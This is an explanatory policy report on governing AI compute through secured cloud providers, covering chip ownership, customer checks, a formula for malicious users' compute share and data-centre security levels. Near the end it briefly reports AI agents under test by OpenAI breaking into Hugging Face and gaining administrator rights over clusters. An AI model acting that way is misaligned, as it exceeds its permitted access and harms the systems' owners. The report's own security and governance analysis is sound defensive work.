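# Governing AI compute through secured cloud providers

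## AI chips, cloud providers and the case for secured compute

Compute governance uses control over computing power to influence who builds AI systems and how people use them. Governments already practise it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Britain and the European Union fund public supercomputers for AI research. One branch of the field focuses on the companies that rent out AI computing power. Its supporters argue that these companies could secure their machines, identify their customers and lightly monitor the work those machines do. They say this would leave criminals, hostile states and runaway AI agents with less computing power.

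In this report, compute means computing power for AI, measured either as a rate (operations per second) or as an amount (total operations). An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A compute provider is a company that makes AI chips available to others over a network, or to its own AI teams. Compute is secured when its provider meets a stated security standard, checks its customers and applies at least light checks to what they run. A malicious user is any person, group, state or AI agent that would use compute to cause serious harm.

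### Chips, clusters and data centres

The neural networks behind today's AI require huge numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for this kind of parallel arithmetic. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images. Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A node is a computer containing several accelerators, a cluster is a group of linked nodes, and a data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power, cooling and network connections.

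Analysts often count chips in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a GPU made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By that measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s.

Large AI clusters use a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) considers a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts across all its sites at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That would power roughly 1.5 million American homes.

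Training and inference are the two kinds of workload, or computing task, that take up most of this capacity. In training, developers run large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means using the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Developers also fine-tune trained models to change their behaviour, which usually takes far less compute than the original training.

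Training a leading model takes thousands of chips or more at once. Running one copy of the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen, according to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues. A company with a billion users runs so many copies that it still needs an enormous number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. Someone running a single copy of a stolen or freely downloadable model needs only the chips for that copy.

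### Who rents and who owns

A large data centre can cost several billion dollars, and its permits and power supply take a long time to arrange. A provider spreads that cost over many customers and runs the machines more cheaply than most of them could. This is the appeal of infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents raw machines and chooses the software. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the usual pricing as a charge per GPU-hour, with separate charges for storage and network traffic. Even the richest AI developers rent, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

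The sellers differ a good deal in size and in what they know about their buyers:

- Hyperscalers are the few very large providers, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI also puts Meta and Oracle in this group, and its *Hyperscalers control most compute* credits the five with 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They divide their chips between cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and products such as search and advertising, though Meta has no cloud division.
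- Smaller GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", mostly serve AI customers. CoreWeave is the largest; Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are others. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a buyer's guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers of all kinds and rated 84.
- Marketplaces match buyers with machines that would otherwise stand idle. eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity* describes one. Some marketplaces rent out one machine at a time, and users told Nanos and colleagues that the quality was a game of "Russian Roulette".
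- Some organisations buy chips for their own use, among them national laboratories and companies that want more control or privacy.

Quite small buyers can now also own AI chips. Fortune's *AI startup B3 has found a compute niche with a rent-to-own model* (2026) describes a doctoral student in Hawaii who had to queue for his university's machines and could not easily rent by the hour because of cost and privacy rules. B3 sells a machine with Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, from $54,516, with 30% down (about $16,400) and the rest paid over five years. No cloud provider has a record of what such a machine is used for.

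A company can also belong to several of these groups. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again. SpaceX, which built data centres for its own AI models, now also leases capacity to Anthropic and Google. On a marketplace, one company may take the customer's order while another holds the machine, and it is not obvious which should do the checking.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

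Sastry and colleagues rest the case for compute governance on four properties of AI chips. They rated each input to AI, and the trained model that comes out, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
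| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large data centers are hard to hide. One that draws tens of megawatts needs permits, cooling equipment and a grid connection, and it usually shows up on satellite images. A determined owner could still put one underground or inside another industrial site. An observer who finds the building still can't tell what its machines are doing, because only the operator can find that out.

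Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. They are also rival goods, because while one customer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Code has neither property once it is public. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and people can keep copying it after the original disappears. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

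Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. No comparable measure exists for the skill of a research team.

The fourth property is that few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chip design is less of a bottleneck than it looked in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs above 90%. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its own TPU chips.

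These properties hold best at large scale, and they weaken as algorithms improve. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that technical progress steadily lowers the compute needed for any given capability. It also mentions AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can but took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the main policies that rely on hardware controls and finds that they assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

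### The proposal in four steps

The argument for secured compute joins ideas that people have mostly put forward separately. In order, it runs:

1. Providers secure the hardware and software that corporate customers use.
2. Security, and whatever else makes these providers attractive, draws demand to them.
3. The providers check their customers and workloads, but lightly.
4. Malicious users are left with a smaller share of the world's compute.

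The first step protects customers as well as the public, since a company that has spent heavily on a model does not want its weights stolen. This gives the second step a commercial basis. Investors have noticed the opportunity, and *Fifty Years requests for startups* calls for a new company to sell AI data centres as secure as classified facilities. "Lightly" in the third step means that the provider checks who the customer is and monitors outward signs such as chip-hours and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data. Stricter oversight would drive honest customers away and so undo the second step.

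The fourth step is a prediction that relies on chips being rival goods. A criminal cannot rent a chip that a secured provider has bought and is using for a bank's work. But the prediction holds only if secured providers hold a growing share of the total supply and their checks work. If manufacturers make more chips for everybody, malicious users may have a smaller share of compute but still more of it than before.

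### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what providers could do. It compares compute providers to airlines, which governments already require to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. Banks have similar duties under money-laundering law. The paper proposes four roles for compute providers that correspond to these duties.

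As a securer, the provider protects the data centre and the customer's work inside it, for example by stopping an intruder from stealing a model's weights. The customer also has to take precautions, because locks and firewalls are of little use if its staff give away their passwords.

As a record keeper, the provider stores basic facts about who used how much compute and when, which it already does for billing. If an AI system later causes financial loss or injury, investigators can use those records to trace who trained or ran it.

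Acting as a verifier takes more active work from the provider. For example, a rule might require developers to notify the government before they train a model above a certain size, and a customer might tell its provider that it is training several small models instead. The provider can compare that statement with the customer's pattern of use and report a mismatch to the regulator.

A cloud provider acting as an enforcer withholds compute. For example, it could refuse to start a very large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

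Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that keeping records and closing accounts were highly feasible, since providers already did both. They thought ordinary security measures would stop opportunists but not well-resourced, persistent experts. They also concluded that a provider could not pick out one dangerous model among a customer's workloads without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Watching a few large customers, or reaching many small ones

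*Governing Through the Cloud* covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its proposed rules would apply to a handful of corporations whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and would largely exempt smaller customers. Much of the paper's reassurance about regulatory burden and privacy depends on this narrow scope. Data-protection law protects individuals far more than companies, so records about a few large firms raise fewer legal difficulties. There are also far fewer providers able to host frontier work than there are banks.

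Keeping compute from malicious users is a different problem. A criminal group doesn't need to train a frontier model if it can download one. If it rented eight H100s for a week, each with a peak of roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, it could perform about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Executive Order 14110, the since-revoked 2023 US order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten thousand times higher.

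Other oversight schemes deliberately leave out small users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes excluding as much hardware as possible that cannot support a large training run, including personal computers, to keep inspection costs down. That makes sense if large training runs are the danger, but it does little about a criminal group with eight chips.

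How much this gap matters depends on which models the group can get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in limits on their use, accepts that malicious users will still get small amounts of compute from consumer GPUs, but argues that they would pose little threat as long as they cannot obtain the weights of powerful models. On this view, the proposal's first step, security, matters most. But some developers publish their weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, cites an argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make control through cloud providers partly obsolete, because people can run them in many other places. The review itself treats oversight through intermediaries such as cloud providers as necessary but insufficient.

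If secured compute is to reduce what malicious users can access, its checks probably have to extend to fairly small customers. That is harder than checking frontier developers, because many small customers are individuals with stronger privacy rights, and the sellers include scores of GPU clouds and marketplaces whose thin margins leave little money for paperwork. The checks would be most likely to catch ambitious misuse, since running thousands of copies of a model at once takes a lot of chips, but even this is uncertain. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software, where more inference brings better results, the compute involved probably wouldn't be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice.

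## What determines the share of compute malicious users can reach

The central claim about secured compute comes down to a weighted average. Let *c* be the fraction of the world's compute that is secured. Malicious users can obtain some part of it, *p*<sub>s</sub>, perhaps by renting under a false name, and some part of everything else, *p*<sub>u</sub>. Their share of the total, *m*, is then:

*m* = *c* · *p*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *c*) · *p*<sub>u</sub>

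Suppose, for illustration, that malicious users can reach 0.1% of secured compute and 1% of the rest. If 60% of compute is secured, they reach 0.06% + 0.40% = 0.46% of the total. If the secured share grows to 80%, they reach 0.08% + 0.20% = 0.28%, about two-fifths less. The table adds two complications and starts with total compute at 100 units.

| Invented case | *c* | *p*<sub>s</sub> | *p*<sub>u</sub> | Share *m* | Total compute | Amount within reach |
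|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.46% | 100 | 0.46 |
| More compute secured | 80% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28% | 100 | 0.28 |
| The same, and total compute doubles | 80% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28% | 200 | 0.56 |
| The same, and refused users crowd into the rest | 80% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.48% | 100 | 0.48 |
| Doubling and crowding together | 80% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.48% | 200 | 0.96 |

When total compute doubles, malicious users have more compute than at the start, even though their share is smaller. Growth of 64% is enough to offset the reduction in the amount of compute they hold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, 64% growth takes between five and six months.

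Crowding, by contrast, occurs when malicious users refused by secured providers turn to unsecured ones. In the example, moving 20 units of compute behind customer checks cuts the amount malicious users can reach there from 0.20 of a unit to 0.02, a loss of 0.18. If they replaced all of it from the 20 units that remain unsecured, *p*<sub>u</sub> would rise to 1.9% and *m* would return to 0.46%. A doubling of *p*<sub>u</sub> therefore means that almost every refused user has found another seller and a few new malicious users have arrived.

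The share of compute malicious users can reach depends on spare capacity. When honest customers move to secured providers, unsecured providers have idle machines and a reason to cut prices. In a shortage, honest customers at every provider outbid the customers whom secured providers have refused.

Securing more compute only helps if *p*<sub>s</sub> is lower than *p*<sub>u</sub>, so adding a provider whose identity checks are a formality doesn't help. Once most compute is secured, the unsecured remainder accounts for most of what malicious users can reach. When 80% is secured, the other 20% accounts for more than 70% of it. Halving *p*<sub>u</sub> would then reduce *m* to 0.18%, while halving *p*<sub>s</sub> would reduce it only to 0.24%.

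There is some reason to expect *p*<sub>s</sub> to be lower. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, explained why in an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*). A provider can cut off a customer at any moment and reset the machine when the rental ends. Neither is possible with a chip that has been shipped abroad.

### Who owns the world's AI compute

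Of the three inputs, only *c* has data, and those data are about ownership. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were running if the lag is three months, or 12 million if it is six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and related estimates divide the 20 million roughly as follows. The figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle and for the last row come from subtraction.

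| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | 7 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies | 1 million | 5% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 4 million | 21% |

The five American hyperscalers' share has risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI. If all five companies met the standard for secured compute, *c* would be about 0.7. Securing the rest would take longer. "Everyone else" includes neoclouds, organisations with their own machines, and projects backed by foreign governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" and which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the "everyone else" group.

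The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Part of their lead comes from chips they design themselves, and their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue has fallen since earlier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's disclosures. The five accounted for slightly over half of that revenue in the quarter ending January 2026.

Hyperscalers also don't rent out all their chips. Only about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division. Large AI developers hold much of the rented capacity under long contracts, and OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Malicious users can't rent those chips, even if providers don't check customers' identities, though they may still try to misuse OpenAI's models through their ordinary interface.

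The concentration of compute in a few AI companies could shrink the share malicious users can reach without any new policy. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. After five years, they would use about 80%. Prices per GPU-hour rose by around 30% in the first part of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes largely to these two companies. Higher prices limit access for university laboratories as well as fraudsters, so they are less targeted than customer checks.

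It would be hard to tell from the same estimates whether a scheme had worked. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, the example's drop from 0.46% to 0.28% means a fall from 92,000 to 56,000. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI activity, similarly notes that a small fraction of all compute can fall within an inspection's margin of error. Evidence on *p*<sub>s</sub> and *p*<sub>u</sub> would have to come from other sources, such as criminal cases or test purchases by people posing as bad customers.

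### Counting graphics cards

Epoch AI's totals cover data-centre chips but not the graphics cards in gaming computers, which some people think are most of the problem. *How to make AI globally safe forever*, a blog post by melonusk, claims that 90% of global compute is in GPUs outside clouds, with almost no security, and proposes moving it into ten to a hundred secure clouds. The post gives no source for the 90%. If that figure were right, securing every existing cloud would only bring *c* to 10%.

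Counting devices overstates the share of compute outside data centres, because most GPUs in personal computers are small graphics circuits built into the main processor. Peddie (2026), in *Q1'26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, forecasts three billion GPUs installed in PCs by 2029, but expects only 12% of PCs to have a separate GPU. Comparing all three billion with 20 million H100-equivalents puts more than 99% of GPUs outside data centres, which makes the claim look right, or even too low.

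A fairer count includes only separate graphics cards for desktop computers. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the industry shipped 44.28 million of them in 2025, nearly ten million more than the year before. Peddie's firm expects 172 million to be in use by 2028, according to PC Gamer. If the 20 million H100-equivalents each count as one device, the 172 million cards make up about 90% of the combined total, which happens to match the claim.

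Gaming cards make up a smaller share when compute is measured in operations per second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s, so one such card has about a third of an H100's power. If all 172 million cards were that powerful, they would add up to 57 million H100-equivalents, or 74% of the combined total, but most are much weaker. For the 90% figure to hold, the average card would have to be slightly more powerful than an H100.

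The claim still fails when laptops are included. If 12% of Peddie's three billion GPUs were separate chips, there would be 360 million of them, and each would need to be half as powerful as an H100 for the claim to be true. The graphics circuits in the remaining computers are far weaker.

The true figure depends on the mix of cards in use, which can't be determined from shipment totals. If the average card had a tenth of an H100's computing power, which is a guess, desktop cards would supply about 17 million H100-equivalents, or 46% of the combined total. Counting them would lower the five hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 38%. Desktop cards' share would shrink over time, because data-centre compute tripled in 2025 and Peddie's firm expects graphics card sales to fall.

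Whether to count consumer GPUs as compute that malicious users can reach depends on the intended use. GPUs scattered across many homes are no use to someone who needs a cluster. A state that tried to buy millions of gaming GPUs would be easy to notice, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that there are probably too few of them for such a plan anyway. The paper proposes exempting consumer GPUs from controls, partly because recalling those already sold would be impractical.

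A small group that only wants to run a downloaded model may need just a few gaming cards from a shop. A plan to verify how people use even tens of AI chips would also have to verify that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards. The number of devices matters most for hijacking, because each computer has to be protected separately.

### When the share matters and when the amount does

The share matters when attackers and defenders compete. Suppose both use AI to search the same software for weaknesses, which the attackers want to exploit and the defenders want to repair. If everyone's compute doubles, each side searches twice as fast and neither gains much on the other. The outcome depends on how much compute the attackers have relative to the defenders, and a fall in *m* shifts that ratio in the defenders' favor.

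Even here *m* is a rough guide, because it compares malicious users' compute with all compute. Much of the world's compute is used to answer chatbot questions or choose which advertisements to show, not to find security holes. If defenders devoted 2% of the world's compute to security, another invented number, the attackers in the example would go from having about a quarter as much compute as the defenders to about a seventh as much.

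The absolute amount of compute matters when a task takes a fixed number of operations. If training a dangerous biological design tool is such a task, a group with enough compute can train it however much compute others have. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the original AlphaFold as an example of a specialised model that needed little compute, about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At the peak speed given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a single H100 would perform that many operations in 14 hours, though in practice it might take a few days. No plausible change in *c* would put a task of that size out of reach.

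Larger tasks leave more room for policy, but a small share can still be a lot of compute. The example's 0.28% is 56,000 H100-equivalents. At peak speed, those could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what GPT-4 took to train, in about 25 hours. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs of that size at once, which also suggests that 56,000 would be enough for one.

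Malicious users don't pool their chips. If 56,000 H100-equivalents are spread over thousands of fraudsters with a few chips each, nobody can train a model like GPT-4, but a single group holding half of them can. The formula gives both cases the same *m*. A scheme that made large clusters very hard to rent anonymously, and small ones only a little harder, could therefore do a lot of good while barely changing the share.

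*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids and waterworks. A cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Infrastructure often runs on software that stays unrepaired for years, because it can't be switched off or because its maker has gone out of business. Defenders have to fix every vulnerability, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, resists attack better.

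Having a larger share of compute than attackers helps defenders less when they can't repair their software quickly. A company that installs repairs within hours can use extra compute to become safer, but a waterworks that can't install them gains little from finding them. Its safety depends on whether anyone has enough compute to carry out the attack.

### Cheaper AI and who gains from it

The cost of a fixed task keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. The hardware function, *f*<sub>h</sub>, converts an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The algorithm function, *f*<sub>a</sub>, converts operations into model performance and improves as algorithms get better. Performance is therefore *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)). They call the combination of the two functions compute efficiency.

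Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of GPUs for machine learning doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these two trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year, or around 160 over four years, which is close to the more than 200-fold drop for ImageNet. The cost of training language models also fell. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price.

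Rising efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Rising efficiency also improves the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where Tucker and colleagues applied them to training data.

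In one illustration, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget. At first, none of them can build a model with a certain "Capability X". After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, after another the company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to more capable models. If Capability X is dangerous, the large investor encounters it first and has time to prepare before the individual can build it.

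The size of that lead also depends on budgets. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. An individual can't increase spending on that scale. The largest developers also keep their best algorithms to themselves, so not everyone benefits equally from the gains.

A performance ceiling is one of several things that can shorten the lead. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which larger budgets barely improved accuracy and smaller developers caught up. If a dangerous capability has such a ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having a better model. They can still run more copies of their model, and a low *m* would help them most in this situation.

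The lead can also disappear suddenly if a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them. The only remaining barrier is then the cost of running the model, not training it, and that cost is falling too. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected past benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models from the sharing site Hugging Face and found that abilities once limited to frontier systems have spread to models that run on consumer devices. One cause is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that they fit in less memory.

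The formula for *m* leaves out efficiency gains, which is a serious omission for tasks that need a fixed amount of compute with a given algorithm. Suppose total compute triples every year, as in 2025, and better algorithms halve the compute a task needs every nine months, as they did in image classification. If malicious users keep a constant share, the number of such tasks they can run grows about 7.6 times a year. Cutting *m* from 0.46% to 0.28% then delays them by about three months, and cutting it tenfold delays them by about fourteen.

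These rates won't hold for every task or indefinitely, but secured compute looks like a way to delay fixed-cost misuse and a poor way to prevent it. Pilz and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They think oversight of the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they want governments to use that time to build defences and prepare to restrict the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

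In 2023, Heim was fairly hopeful about the interval. He told Wiblin that most people would use the best models available and not want to do harm, and that large, legitimate organisations would keep an advantage over those who did. Wiblin was less comfortable, pointing out that a dependable defence might mean AI systems fighting each other faster than any person could follow.

### Treating chips like uranium

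Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident in controlling compute. Their national security strategy aims in part to keep dangerous AI away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They call the hardware side of this effort "compute security," and its goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium."

A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had taken old chips out of service. Chips could also confirm their own location and shut down in the wrong country.

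Hendrycks and colleagues argue that restricting chips would substantially limit what rogue actors can do, because compute and capability are closely linked. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard benchmarks.

Limiting malicious users' share of compute puts them at a disadvantage at any given moment, because the side with more compute can be expected to have the better model. The limit is less effective over time because better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink in this way. A terrorist group held to the same number of chips for five years will fall far behind Google but will still be able to do things in the fifth year that Google could not do in the first.

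Besides controls on chips, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models. They warn that once someone publishes the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, nobody can take them back.

Compute security would complement secured cloud providers because it affects a different term of the formula. Customer checks raise *c* and keep *p*<sub>s</sub> low, while tracking chips lowers *p*<sub>u</sub> because fewer end up with unknown owners. In the example, halving *p*<sub>u</sub> after 80% of compute was secured reduced *m* by about another third. The two policies would also have to agree on who counts as malicious. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence for the great powers, with good reason. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips. A government that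 treated all of it as hostile would calculate a malicious share more than ten times the example's, and customer checks at American clouds would hardly change it.

Rapid growth in the stock of AI compute makes it easier to raise *c*. Hendrycks and colleagues expect security features to spread as new chips replace old ones. Because the stock tripled in 2025, about two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of that year was less than a year old. If the stock tripled again each year and every new chip went to a secured provider, *c* would rise from zero to 67% in one year and 89% in two, even if all the older chips stayed outside secured providers. At 30% growth a year, *c* would take more than two and a half years to reach 50%.

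## Securing data centres, chips and the software on them

Customer checks do little to stop an attacker who can access a provider's machines without becoming a customer. An attacker might steal chips, copy a model's weights and run them elsewhere, or hijack machines and use them remotely. In the formula for *m*, hijacking raises *p*<sub>s</sub>, and stolen chips add to the unsecured compute. Stolen weights leave *m* unchanged but make the attacker's existing compute more dangerous.

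When a customer rents raw machines, the provider and the customer divide the defence roughly as follows:

| Layer | Who secures it | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Building and staff access | Provider | Theft of chips; theft of weights by people on site |
| Supply chain | Provider for hardware, customer for its own software and data | Theft of weights and hijacking through planted parts or code |
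| Firmware and secure boot | Provider | Hijacking that survives a wipe of the machine |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Theft of weights and hijacking by another customer |
| Network isolation | Provider between customers, customer within its own cluster | Spread of a break-in; copying weights out |
| Customer accounts | Customer, with the provider's tools | Hijacking and theft of weights with stolen passwords |

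### From the front door to the customer's password

Guards and locked doors protect model weights as well as chips, because anyone who can touch a machine can attach something to it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Staff can also be a danger, such as the Google engineer described in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) who took more than 500 documents about chip design. The strictest sites let nobody into sensitive rooms alone. Customers can't improve this security themselves and can only choose a provider that does it well.

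Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by Jeffrey, the head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gives the example of the F-35 fighter. Chinese hackers stole many of its plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors. Providers can vet their suppliers and test parts for tampering, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that they have limited bargaining power because so few companies make AI hardware. Customers themselves have to vet the software libraries and training data they bring in.

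Firmware is the software built into a machine's components, and it runs before the operating system starts. An attacker who alters it may keep control even after the provider wipes the disks for the next customer. Secure boot guards against this by making each piece of start-up software check the signature on the next and halting the machine if a signature is wrong. But signature checks can be faulty. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in early 2025 that a weakness in AMD's signature check allowed malicious microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's instructions, to load.

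Servers also contain small extra computers that run their own firmware. Staff use one of these, the management controller, to restart or reinstall a server remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in on the network linking these controllers can spread across a whole cluster. Advanced network cards contain another such computer, which often enforces the separation between customers. By default, it trusts whoever administers the server, which in a GPU cloud is often the customer. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports at least one rented machine with a link to that computer left open.

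A hypervisor splits one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so that customers can't read each other's data. Some clouds separate customers only with containers, which are lighter but share the host's operating system, so one flaw can expose every customer on the machine. The largest AI laboratories avoid sharing by renting whole machines, and they generally give the provider only read access to their systems. They then have to secure the operating system themselves.

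Network isolation keeps each customer's traffic separate and limits how far an intruder can get from a single machine, but it is easy to get wrong. On one cluster they rented for testing, Nanos and colleagues could list 532 host names and connection points, including those of other customers. At another provider, their four machines couldn't reach each other, but the researchers could see 80 machines on the network.

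Stolen weights would also leave through the network. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report with input from 21 experts, notes that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them hard to move unnoticed. If a provider capped outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take about 116 days to transfer. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would not stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate work.

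Customers are mostly responsible for securing their own accounts. The provider offers tools such as two-step login, but the customer decides who gets access and how much each person can do. Lapsus$, a hacking group with no state backing, tricked its way into Nvidia and took the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees, according to Jeffrey. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They took login details from one exposed service and had administrator rights over several clusters two days after they started, according to Nanos and colleagues.

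### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each class. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of the corresponding class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives only a few examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
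|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats |
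| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

RAND also asks for independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

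The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough to hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote the levels for AI developers with weights to protect, and they cover only that protection, so a provider could meet a high level and still rent machines to a fraudster.

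### What the highest level demands

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what it would require. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

The design has no connection to any outside network. The model weights sit in an inner zone within a single building, where the hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Only software that the organisation has tested and signed can run in the inner zone. Staff go through vetting modelled on government clearances, but the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the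 government's help.

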